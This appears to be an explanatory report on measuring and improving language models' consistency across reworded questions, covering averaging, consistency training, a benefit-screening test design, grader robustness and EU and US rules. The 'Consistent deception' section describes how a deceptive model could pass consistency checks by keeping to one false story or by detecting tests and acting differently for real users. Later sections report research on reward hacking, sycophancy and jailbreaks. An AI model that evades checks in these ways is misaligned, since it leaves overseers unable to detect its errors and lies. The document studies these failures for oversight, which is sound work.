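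Oesterheld calls the experiment preliminary and announced a fuller paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) describes a set of three benchmarks that the same group published in August.

### Errors that survive every rewording

If Claude Opus 4 misunderstands the argument about Aunt Dahlia, it may well misunderstand every paraphrase in the same way. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how common such errors are on finance questions with known answers. They rewrote each question in up to ten ways, with three versions of each, and gave them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored consistency from 0 to 1, and 60% of the wrong answers had a score of at least 0.8. In more than three quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

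Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones, so consistency was still informative. Consistent answers accounted for most of the errors because they made up about 90% of all answers. An overseer who accepted only consistent answers would reduce the error rate among accepted answers from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Asking a second model helped less than we might hope. Both models were wrong on 282 of the 4,264 items they shared. If their errors had been independent, we would expect about 45. Some of this overlap must come from questions that are difficult for any model.

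The 60% figure slightly exaggerates the problem because one of the ten rewrites negates the question, which changes the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues count a repeated answer as consistent even for that rewrite. A check that required the answer to change would have caught those repeated answers as errors.

### Consistent deception

A model deceiving its overseer can also pass consistency checks if its answers all fit the same false story. Fluri and colleagues hope these checks will expose dishonest models, assuming that consistency is easier when telling the truth. That may be true of a model that makes up a new story in each context, since it has no access to its other answers, but not of one that follows a fixed rule, such as always denying a particular fact.

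A model could also recognise that it is being tested and rewrite each question into a standard form before answering, so that equivalent questions get matching answers. If it did not do this for ordinary users, its answers to them would be less consistent than the overseer's tests suggested.

A failed consistency check is still usually conclusive, provided that the rewrites are sound, but it is a little less conclusive for forecasts. A Dutch book shows only that the predictions are inconsistent with each other. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't show that either one is inaccurate. Fluri and colleagues also make an exception for forecasts that influence events. If a public prediction that a bank will fail would cause it to fail, and a reassuring one would save it, either prediction could turn out to be right.

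The defenders can add that wrong answers are harder to keep consistent across a larger set of related questions. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world.

Suppose two valves are both closed, but the overseer can't see them. The overseer asks a model six yes/no questions: whether valve 1 is open, whether it is closed, the same two questions about valve 2, whether both valves are open, and whether at least one is. There are 64 possible sets of answers, but only four are consistent, because the valves can be in only four states. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would pass a consistency check one time in 16.

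A model that gets exactly one answer wrong will always fail the consistency check, because any two consistent sets of answers differ in at least three places. If it gets each question wrong 10% of the time, independently, the chance that it gives a consistent but false set of answers is about 0.15%. The overseer could instead ask all 16 yes/no questions that differ in their truth conditions, such as whether exactly one valve is open. Any two consistent sets would then differ in eight answers, and the chance would fall to about one in 77 million.

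The defenders are right about independent errors, but a model can pass every time by answering all 16 questions as if valve 1 were open, whether it does so deliberately or by mistake. Asking more questions about these two valves would not help, because three of the four consistent sets of answers would still be false.

An independent fact can rule out those false stories. Suppose an open valve would always let something through. If a gauge shows that nothing is flowing, the overseer knows that neither valve is open and can reject the model's story. A gauge that showed only that the valves weren't both open would not rule out the story. Asking more questions is therefore most useful against consistent errors and lies when the questions connect the model's claims to something the overseer can check.

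## Making models more invariant by averaging and by training

When a model contradicts itself, an overseer can treat the contradiction as a sign of error or try to remove it. The overseer can remove some contradictions by combining the model's answers differently, without changing the model.

### Averaging over rewrites

Imel and Qi's repair, which averages a model's reports for a claim and its opposite, is a special case of a more general method. The general method asks the model about a claim in several wordings, some of which may reverse the correct answer. It uses a separate context for each wording and records the probability of Yes. If a wording reverses the correct answer, the method subtracts that probability from one. The average of the resulting numbers is the judge's probability for the claim.

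This judge is exactly invariant on the family if every wording in the family generates the same family, because the judge then always averages the same numbers. For example, suppose one rewrite swaps "open" and "closed" in a question about a valve, and another swaps the order in which the prompt lists Yes and No. Doing either twice restores the original prompt, so we get the same four prompts whichever one we start from. But if a language model writes five new paraphrases of each question it receives, two equivalent questions will usually produce different families, and their averages may differ.

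Averaging also limits the judge's error. Let p₁, ..., pₙ be the probabilities after flipping, p̄ their average, and y the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). Squaring is a convex function, which means that the square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares. The errors pᵢ − y have the average p̄ − y, so

(p̄ − y)² ≤ average of (pᵢ − y)².

Expanding the squares shows that the difference between the two sides is the variance of the pᵢ. Averaging therefore helps most when the pᵢ vary most across wordings, and it doesn't help when every wording produces the same error.

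Suppose the valve is open and the model gives these answers:

| Prompt | Probability of Yes | Implied probability of "open" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it open? (Yes listed first) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Is it open? (No listed first) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Is it closed? (Yes listed first) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Is it closed? (No listed first) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The average is 0.65, with a squared error of 0.1225. This is lower than the four prompts' average squared error of 0.165, but much higher than the best prompt's 0.01.

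The guarantee doesn't apply to majority votes. If a judge gives the right verdict under only one of three wordings, picking a wording at random gives the right verdict a third of the time, but the majority verdict is always wrong.

The method needs one call per wording, or more if the tester has to estimate each probability by sampling. Each additional two-way rewrite doubles the number of wordings, so five rewrites need 32 calls per question and ten need 1,024. Averaging over a random sample of wordings takes fewer calls but is only approximately invariant. With as much variance as in the example, two averages of ten random wordings each would typically differ by about 0.09.

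### Translating questions into logic

A language model can also translate a question into formulas and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that works out what follows from them. A sound and complete solver gives the same verdict on logically equivalent formulas, provided that it finishes. If rewording the question changes the verdict, the model must have translated the two wordings into formulas that aren't equivalent.

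*Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines one way this happens. If a problem calls the same people "students" in one sentence and "pupils" in another, a model may translate the two words into different symbols, and the solver then can't connect the sentences. Li and colleagues reworded five collections of logic problems so that repeated concepts appeared under different names. The figures below are averages over six combinations of problems and solvers.

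| Translator | Original problems | Reworded problems | Reworded, with a concept table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72% | 37% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 57% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 49% | 80% |

(Li and colleagues also report a fall from 51% to 24%. This can't be an average over their four models, because the three in the table would by themselves put the average for the original problems above 60%.)

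GPT-4 averaged 0.41 surplus symbols per concept on the reworded problems, compared with 0.02 on the originals. Telling models to use consistent symbols and giving them examples made no significant difference. The concept table worked better. The model lists the expressions it has met for each concept, gives them a single symbol, and revises its earlier formulas when the table changes. Even when GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 used the table for both sets of problems, their accuracy was still about ten points lower on the reworded ones. Most of the remaining errors that Li and colleagues examined came from mistranslated logical relations. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly, since raters gave them between 4.2 and 4.9 out of 5.

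These translators are old, and newer models may keep track of synonyms better. But any translator has to assign a meaning to the English, so the doubts about "if" and "all" apply at this step too.

Liu and colleagues, who rewrote the puzzles about Aurora, built LoGIST, a system that feeds the formal structure of each puzzle back into the language model. LoGIST turns the puzzle into a decision diagram, which is a flowchart that tests the basic sentences in a fixed order. For "If A then B", it tests A first. If A is false, the result is "true", and otherwise the result depends on B. Once the program merges duplicate branches and removes tests that don't affect the result, equivalent formulas with the same basic sentences produce the same flowchart. Comparing two finished diagrams is easy, but building them can be hard because some grow exponentially. LoGIST then converts the diagram into a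 list of numbers that the language model can use as it reasons.

### Losses that penalise disagreement

Training can make the model itself more invariant, so that a single call is enough. A loss function measures how badly a model is doing, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. In its simplest form, a consistency loss is the distance between the model's outputs or internal states, f, on two related prompts:

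loss = d(f(x), f(x′)).

Yadla, in *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*, adds a penalty of this kind to the usual loss for wrong answers. In outline,

loss = (loss for wrong answers) + λ × (distance between the internal states for x and x′),

where x and x′ are logically equivalent and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Yadla calls the method contrastive consistency tuning.

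Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, penalise answers that break a logical rule. They use the "semantic loss" from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). It treats the model's probabilities as independent, calculates the chance that the rule holds, and takes the negative logarithm. If a model gives probability p to a claim and q to its negation, exactly one should be true, so

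loss = −ln(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q).

For "if A then B", with probabilities p and q, the rule fails only when A is true and B is false, so

loss = −ln(1 − p(1 − q)).

The negation loss rewards certainty as well as coherence. Probabilities of 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation are coherent because they sum to one, but they have a loss of 0.54, while 1 and 0 have a loss of zero. A model trained this way may therefore become more confident than its evidence justifies.

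Other methods train a model to ignore something added to a prompt, such as a user's opinion. They target sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, record the model's response y to the clean question, then train it to give that response to the version with the opinion:

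loss = −log P(y | question with opinion).

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare this method with one that acts on internal activity:

loss = average of ‖h(question with opinion) − h₀(clean question)‖².

Here h₀ is the model's activity before training, and the average covers the layers and the tokens that both versions share at the end of the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies similar losses to other internal quantities, including the attention weights.

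A question with an opinion attached isn't logically equivalent to the question alone, and the opinion can be evidence about the answer. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so their model was right to ignore it. But a model that learned to ignore every opinion would also ignore informative ones, such as a doctor's opinion on a medical question.

### Gains and transfer

Yadla's method cut the rate of contradictions by 19 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and preserved overall accuracy.

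Calanzone and colleagues' results show that training on one relation may do little for another. They trained Llama 2 7B on facts and rules about things such as albatrosses and daffodils. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Training | Knows the facts | "If A then B" | Contrapositive | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Facts only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
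| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Both rules together | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Training on implications raised the score for the rules to 0.98 but raised the score for their contrapositives to only 0.52. The contrapositives contain negated statements, and this model almost always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Training on both relations solved most of this problem but lowered the score for facts from 0.98 to 0.75. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 52 to 62.

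LoGIST transferred better. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on puzzles with plain "if" rules, then tested it on a mixture of logical rewrites. With three training methods, LoGIST reduced the share of changed answers from 19.0% to 15.8%, from 30.6% to 13.9%, and from 37.1% to 16.6%. Accuracy on the rewritten puzzles rose by 2 to 4 points. However, the original and the rewrite come with the same diagram, so a model that relied on the diagram alone would never change its answer. The remaining changes suggest that the wording still has a lot of influence. Writing the diagram out as text in the prompt raised the first of these rates from 19.0% to 21.3%.

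Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist a user's suggested answer. Before training, a wrong suggestion made the model 23 percentage points more likely to pick that answer, and afterwards only 3 points. For eight other biasing influences that were left out of the training, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for a model trained on its own answers to questions without biasing text. But when the model compared two texts, swapping their order changed its choice almost as often as before (49% of the time, down from 51%). Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. A contrapositive doesn't contain any either, so training against sycophancy may do little to make a model's judgments consistent across logically equivalent rewrites.

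In Irpan and colleagues' tests, training on responses raised the rate at which Gemma 3 27B resisted a wrong suggestion from 67.8% to 79.5%, and training on internal activity raised it to 80.1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly both times. Training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had larger side effects. Training on responses cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered, among those that looked harmful, also fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training would help.

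### Consistently wrong answers

The main objection to these methods is that a model can satisfy a consistency loss without being accurate. The implication loss is zero for a model that rejects every statement, and the negation loss is zero for one that assigns probability 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one.

Calanzone and colleagues saw something close to the constant case when they fine-tuned a smaller model, Macaw, on statements labelled true or false, about 90% of which were false. The model then tended to call everything false, and its score for facts fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Even so, its answers still satisfied 72% of the implications that applied to them, compared with 83% before. The training did not reward consistency, but a developer who looked only at the consistency score would have missed most of the damage.

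Chua's and Irpan's methods are less prone to this problem because they compare the new model with fixed responses or activity from the old one, which a constant output wouldn't match. However, Irpan and colleagues noticed that models trained on responses explained their refusals less than models trained on internal activity, and they suggest that training on responses may reduce variety.

A model trained on fixed targets learns whatever faults they contain. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to misbehave in known ways and then applied seven consistency methods. Irpan's internal-activity method reduced reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) in all 20 runs, by 55 percentage points on average. But it increased sycophancy by 19 points on average and reduced it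 in only two of 20 runs. Chua's method reduced reward hacking by 49 points and increased sycophancy by 10.

Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the responses they learned from were often sycophantic too. This would explain why the result seems to contradict the earlier successes against sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts, and they kept only jailbreak examples where the model had refused the plain request. They warn that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

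Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. This fits their results, but agreement may not be the whole cause. Training a model on generated responses chosen by a separate reward model, without any test of agreement, also reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. In a comparison of Llama models, the increase was about 20 points for base models and close to zero for those already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani advise correcting stable faults before consistency training and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards.

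### Keeping inconsistency as a warning sign

Even training that does no direct harm can make errors harder to find. On Zhang and colleagues' finance questions, an overseer who accepted only consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third. If training made every answer consistent but corrected none, the overseer would accept them all and lose this benefit, although the model would look more reliable.

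Some systems use disagreement to decide when to check an answer. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) combines five language-model classifiers with a formal solver as a tiebreaker, on the hypothesis that disagreement signals likely errors. If training made the classifiers agree on a wrong answer, the solver would not be used to check it.

Averaging avoids this problem if the program reports the spread of the answers along with their average. An estimate of 0.65 for the valve deserves more checking if the answers range from 0.4 to 0.9 than if every prompt gives 0.65.

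One way to discourage bland answers in training is to divide the squared difference between answers to equivalent wordings by the variance of answers across different questions, as Oesterheld does when scoring judges. If a model moves all its answers halfway towards 0.5, both quantities fall to a quarter, so the ratio stays the same. A judge that always gives the same answer gets zero divided by zero, which a tester can count as a failure. LoGIST, which learns to represent diagrams, deals with a similar problem by moving the representations of matching diagrams closer together and those of different diagrams of similar size further apart. Neither method detects a model that is consistently wrong, so developers still need some questions with known answers.

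Developers can also keep some logical relations out of the training and use them only for testing. Calanzone and colleagues' implication-trained model would have looked excellent if tested only on implication, but it scored 0.01 on negation. These tests lose their value if developers repeatedly choose the model that does best on them, because that selection works like a slow form of training. Developers can check whether inconsistency still signals errors after training by using questions with known answers to measure how well it predicts errors before and after.

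## What invariance oversight should require

An overseer can look for contradictions and remove some of them, but someone still has to decide how much agreement to demand.

### The strongest and weakest demands

The strongest demand is that a model judge all equivalent questions the same way. Every contradiction involves a wrong answer, and a person who wrongly loses a benefit is harmed just as much when the equivalence was hard to spot. A rule without exceptions is also harder to exploit. If a model refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another, people can keep rewording the request until the model grants it, and they will look for wordings the overseer didn't test.

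No model can judge all logically equivalent statements alike while staying honest about its uncertainty, because it would have to recognise every logical truth. Since every model fails this standard, an overseer can't use it to choose between models.

The weakest requirement is accuracy alone. Accuracy on every wording guarantees invariance, so an overseer who measures accuracy thoroughly doesn't need a separate test. A separate test may even do harm, because a developer can pass it by making a model repeat its mistakes across wordings. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can strengthen a model's existing faults. In Paleka and colleagues' forecasting tests, results on the paraphrase and negation checks were not reliably related to accuracy. On this view, the overseer should spend the money on more questions with known answers.

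This is good advice when the overseer has an answer key and can test the wordings that people will use. Often there is no key, and most accuracy tests use only one wording. Average accuracy can also hide errors that depend on wording, which can lead to different results for two households in the same situation.

### What to demand of each kind of rewrite

A more workable standard depends on what a rewrite requires of the reader.

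| Kind of rewrite | Examples | What an overseer may demand |
|---|---|---|
| Any competent reader sees the equivalence | Listing facts or answer options in another order; a single negation | Agreement within sampling error |
| The equivalence takes work to find | Several nested negations; a rule with exceptions rewritten as a list of cases | Agreement once someone points out the equivalence |
| The rewrite shifts the topic or carries information | 90% survival and 10% mortality; a different default when evidence is missing | A reason for the difference that survives the side-by-side test |

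(For a rewrite that reverses the correct answer, such as a single negation, "agreement" means giving the opposite answer.)

The overseer should sort rewrites by testing whether people recognise them as equivalent to the original. Logical form is a poor guide, since one double negation is easy to read and a thousand are not. If nearly all trained readers recognise an equivalence unaided, a model that people trust with the same work should give both versions the same judgment.

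When an equivalence takes work to find, the overseer can add a short explanation of it to both prompts and ask again in separate contexts. A model that accepts the explanation and still gives different verdicts violates Hacking's rule, which requires equal probabilities for sentences that a thinker knows to be equivalent. But a model might accept an explanation only because it is in the prompt, so the overseer should also include pairs that aren't equivalent, with faulty explanations that a good judge will reject. A contradiction that disappears after the explanation is still a mistake and should count against the model's accuracy.

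### A test for a model that screens benefit claims

Suppose an agency wants a model to screen claims for housing benefit. The model reads the agency's rules, the facts on the form and the claimant's statement, and outputs Yes or No for whether the household qualifies. The agency pays the claim if the output is Yes and otherwise refuses it.

The agency should start with the parts of the prompt that vary between claimants, which are their statements and possibly the order of the facts. The question is the same for everyone, so wording it badly causes errors but doesn't favour one claimant's phrasing over another's. In similar work, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when models decided legal disputes, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

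The agency chooses four rewrites whose equivalence any caseworker would see:

1. The form lists the facts in another order.
2. The claimant's statement gives the same facts in other words, such as "My employer reduced my hours in May" for "They cut my hours in May".
3. The prompt lists No before Yes.
4. The question is whether the household fails to qualify, which reverses the correct answer.

The test draws 1,000 past claims at random and has the model answer each wording twice, in separate contexts. It should use the same software that will process real claims. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its rating of a summary 99.8% of the time when called directly, but only 68.4% of the time inside agent software that sent the summaries in batches of fifty.

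Two answers per wording are enough for a simple score. After flipping the answers to the reversed question, a claim scores:

- 1 if both answers to the original wording are opposite to both answers to the rewrite,
- −½ if the model contradicts itself under both wordings,
- 0 otherwise.

With two answers per wording, the unbiased estimate used in paraphrase tests takes exactly these values. Its average is (p − q)², where p and q are the chances that the model finds the household eligible under the two wordings. This average is zero if wording makes no difference.

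The agency sets a limit of 0.02 on the average score. An average of 0.02 could mean that the verdict always flips on 2% of claims, or that every claim's chance of a Yes shifts by 14 percentage points, since 0.14² is about 0.02. The limit is strict but realistic for easy cases. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the answer options changed between 0% and 2.4% of Gemma 4 31B's labels in three simple classification tasks. To allow for sampling error, the agency requires the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to fall below the limit.

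Here are some invented results:

| Rewrite | Claims scoring 1 | Claims scoring −½ | Average score | Upper end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of facts | 9 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.012 | Pass |
| Claimant's words | 14 | 6 | 0.011 | 0.017 | Pass |
| Order of Yes and No | 5 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.006 | Pass |
| Reversed question | 31 | 8 | 0.027 | 0.036 | Fail |

Because the model fails the test, the agency shouldn't let it refuse claims on its own. A simple remedy is to ask the model both the original and the reversed question about every claim, and to send any conflict to a caseworker who can't see the model's answers. Conflicts are worth a caseworker's time because they can indicate an unreliable verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models compared pairs of answers, and their verdicts matched the reference 60% to 69% of the time when the verdict stayed the same after the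 answers were swapped, but only 47% to 51% when it changed. The agency should then retest the whole procedure on new claims, because the remedy may happen to suit the old ones. If the procedure fails again, the agency shouldn't use the model for refusals.

The agency needs two checks besides the score. A model that decided every claim at random would score zero on average, so the agency also limits how often two answers to an identical prompt may differ. To the claimant, a refusal that depends on chance is as arbitrary as one that depends on wording. A model that consistently refused everyone would pass both tests, so the agency also compares the verdicts with decisions that caseworkers have checked.

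The agency can also test an equivalence that is harder to recognize. Its rule might be that a low-income household qualifies unless it has large savings and no disabled member. The rewrite might say that a household qualifies if it has a low income and no large savings, or a low income and a disabled member. Many readers would need a table of the eight possible combinations to be sure that the two rules match. The agency runs the claims under both rules, then runs them again with the table added to both prompts. It applies the 0.02 limit only to the second run.

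Suppose the agency instructs a model in one prompt to pay unless the file shows that the household doesn't qualify, and in another to refuse unless the file shows that it does. The model should give different verdicts when a bank statement is missing, and it can cite the missing statement as the reason. The agency can check this reason by adding the statement to both files and seeing whether the verdicts then agree.

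### How much to demand for the stakes

The four main tests need ten answers per claim, or 10,000 in all. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for five 2026 language models. At those prices, the four tests would cost between $3 and $73, though long claim files would cost more.

Human checking is the larger expense. If three readers each spend two minutes confirming that a reworded statement preserves the facts, 1,000 statements take 100 hours. Changes to the agency's own question take much less time to check, because one check covers every claim.

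Stricter limits also require larger samples. If no verdict flips in n claims, the agency can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below about 3/n. It would need 300 claims without a flip to show a rate below 1%, and 30,000 to show a rate below 0.01%.

For a model that recommends films, even the basic test may not be worth the trouble. But if an agency handles 100,000 claims a year and rewording always flips the model's verdict on 2% of them, 2,000 households would be affected, which seems too many if a refusal can lead to eviction. The agency could pay for a stricter test, but it may do better to let the model approve claims and send every refusal to a person. The effects of wording would then mostly waste the agency's money and staff time, rather than lead to evictions.

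### Testing the graders

Overseers increasingly use language models to grade other models' outputs. If a grader's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions, so does the oversight.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 graders on 880 items. Each grader judged every item under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and then repeated both judgments. The table shows how much less often a grader's judgments matched across the two wordings than across repeats of the same wording.

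| Task | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

For a yes/no question, this loss estimates the same (p − q)² as in the benefit test, so all four averages exceed the agency's limit. But once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the first two clearly exceeded 2 points. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", that loss fell to 7.4 points.

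Newer graders aren't always more consistent. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 and Qwen3.8-27B lost 20.8. The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently confirmed that the instructions in each pair require the same judgment.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report larger effects with five versions of each instruction. They measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For five models, kappa averaged 0.40 across rewordings, compared with 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same. Some rewordings change the question. One asks whether a response is understandable, and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", a higher standard. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because ten people given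 the same reworded instructions reached a kappa of 0.80.

Those models ran with almost no random sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, Subasic and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.39 for identical instructions, so ordinary sampling can change a grader's judgments as much as rewording does.

Even the numbers on a rating scale affect AI graders' scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels but kept their descriptions, then converted the scores back. This affected every grader to some degree, and a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters did worse than one with 27 billion on four of five benchmarks.

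Graders have become much less sensitive to the order of the answers they compare. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers and subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is rerun. The swap changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two models from 2024, but at most 6% for five from 2026. Commercial models that return probabilities instead of text were more sensitive. The swap changed up to 24% of their verdicts, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

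The improvement may not extend to every model and task. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order had some effect in 908 cases, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed little preference for either position.

The way testers read a verdict can exaggerate these effects. Testers often take the verdict from the first token of the reply, but some graders begin with an explanation. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs where the grader did not start with a verdict. Swapping the answers changed 89.7% of the verdicts read from the first token, but only 47.5% of those read from the full reply.

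Graders also need tests in which the verdict should change, because a grader that ignores its criterion would look very stable in a paraphrase test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical conversations the same but reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in another, though a small model wrote the reversed criteria and some may be faulty.

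An overseer can reduce these problems by replacing five-point ratings with yes/no criteria where possible, and by averaging over several wordings and both orders. Subasic and colleagues describe a selective method that gets 86% of the benefit of averaging over five wordings, while making about twice as many calls as a single wording requires.

Human overseers should face the same tests. In earlier work cited by Subasic and colleagues, paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between human annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a similar scale. Before rejecting a model that narrowly misses its limit, the benefits agency should find out how often its caseworkers change their decisions when someone reorders the same file. Otherwise it might replace the model with people who are less consistent.

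### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". This could cover a model that gives different verdicts on the same claim, but the article sets no test or tolerance and doesn't mention rewording. It requires providers to declare accuracy metrics and the Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with these provisions.

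According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefit screening, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. A transitional rule gives older systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. An agency that already uses a screening model may therefore not have to comply until then, unless it significantly changes its design.

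Technical standards could supply the missing tests, but the relevant ones are unfinished. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, has an entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework* that lists a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, dated January 2027. DIN also lists a separate part on robustness, which began only in August 2026. ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting a specification for assessing systems that turn text prompts into text. None of these catalogue entries mentions rewording.

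In the United States, the standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend repeated runs and "semantically equivalent rephrasings", and to have testers report how much the results change. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 leading models as agents and found that they often handled technical faults well but could fail when someone reworded an instruction. The researchers note that the draft already discusses sensitivity to prompts, but argue that the problem is more widespread than the draft suggests.

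Guidance for graders is also limited. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science represents nine countries and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says testers should compare a model grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample. It lists using several graders or sets of criteria as an option. A grader could match people well on average under one wording and still change many of its verdicts under another.

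Developers could publish the results of rewording tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A useful entry would give the rewrites used, the number of questions, the model's accuracy, how often its answers changed when the same question was repeated, and how much more often they changed when the question was reworded. The benefits agency could then rule out unsuitable models before its staff spent 100 hours checking reworded statements.
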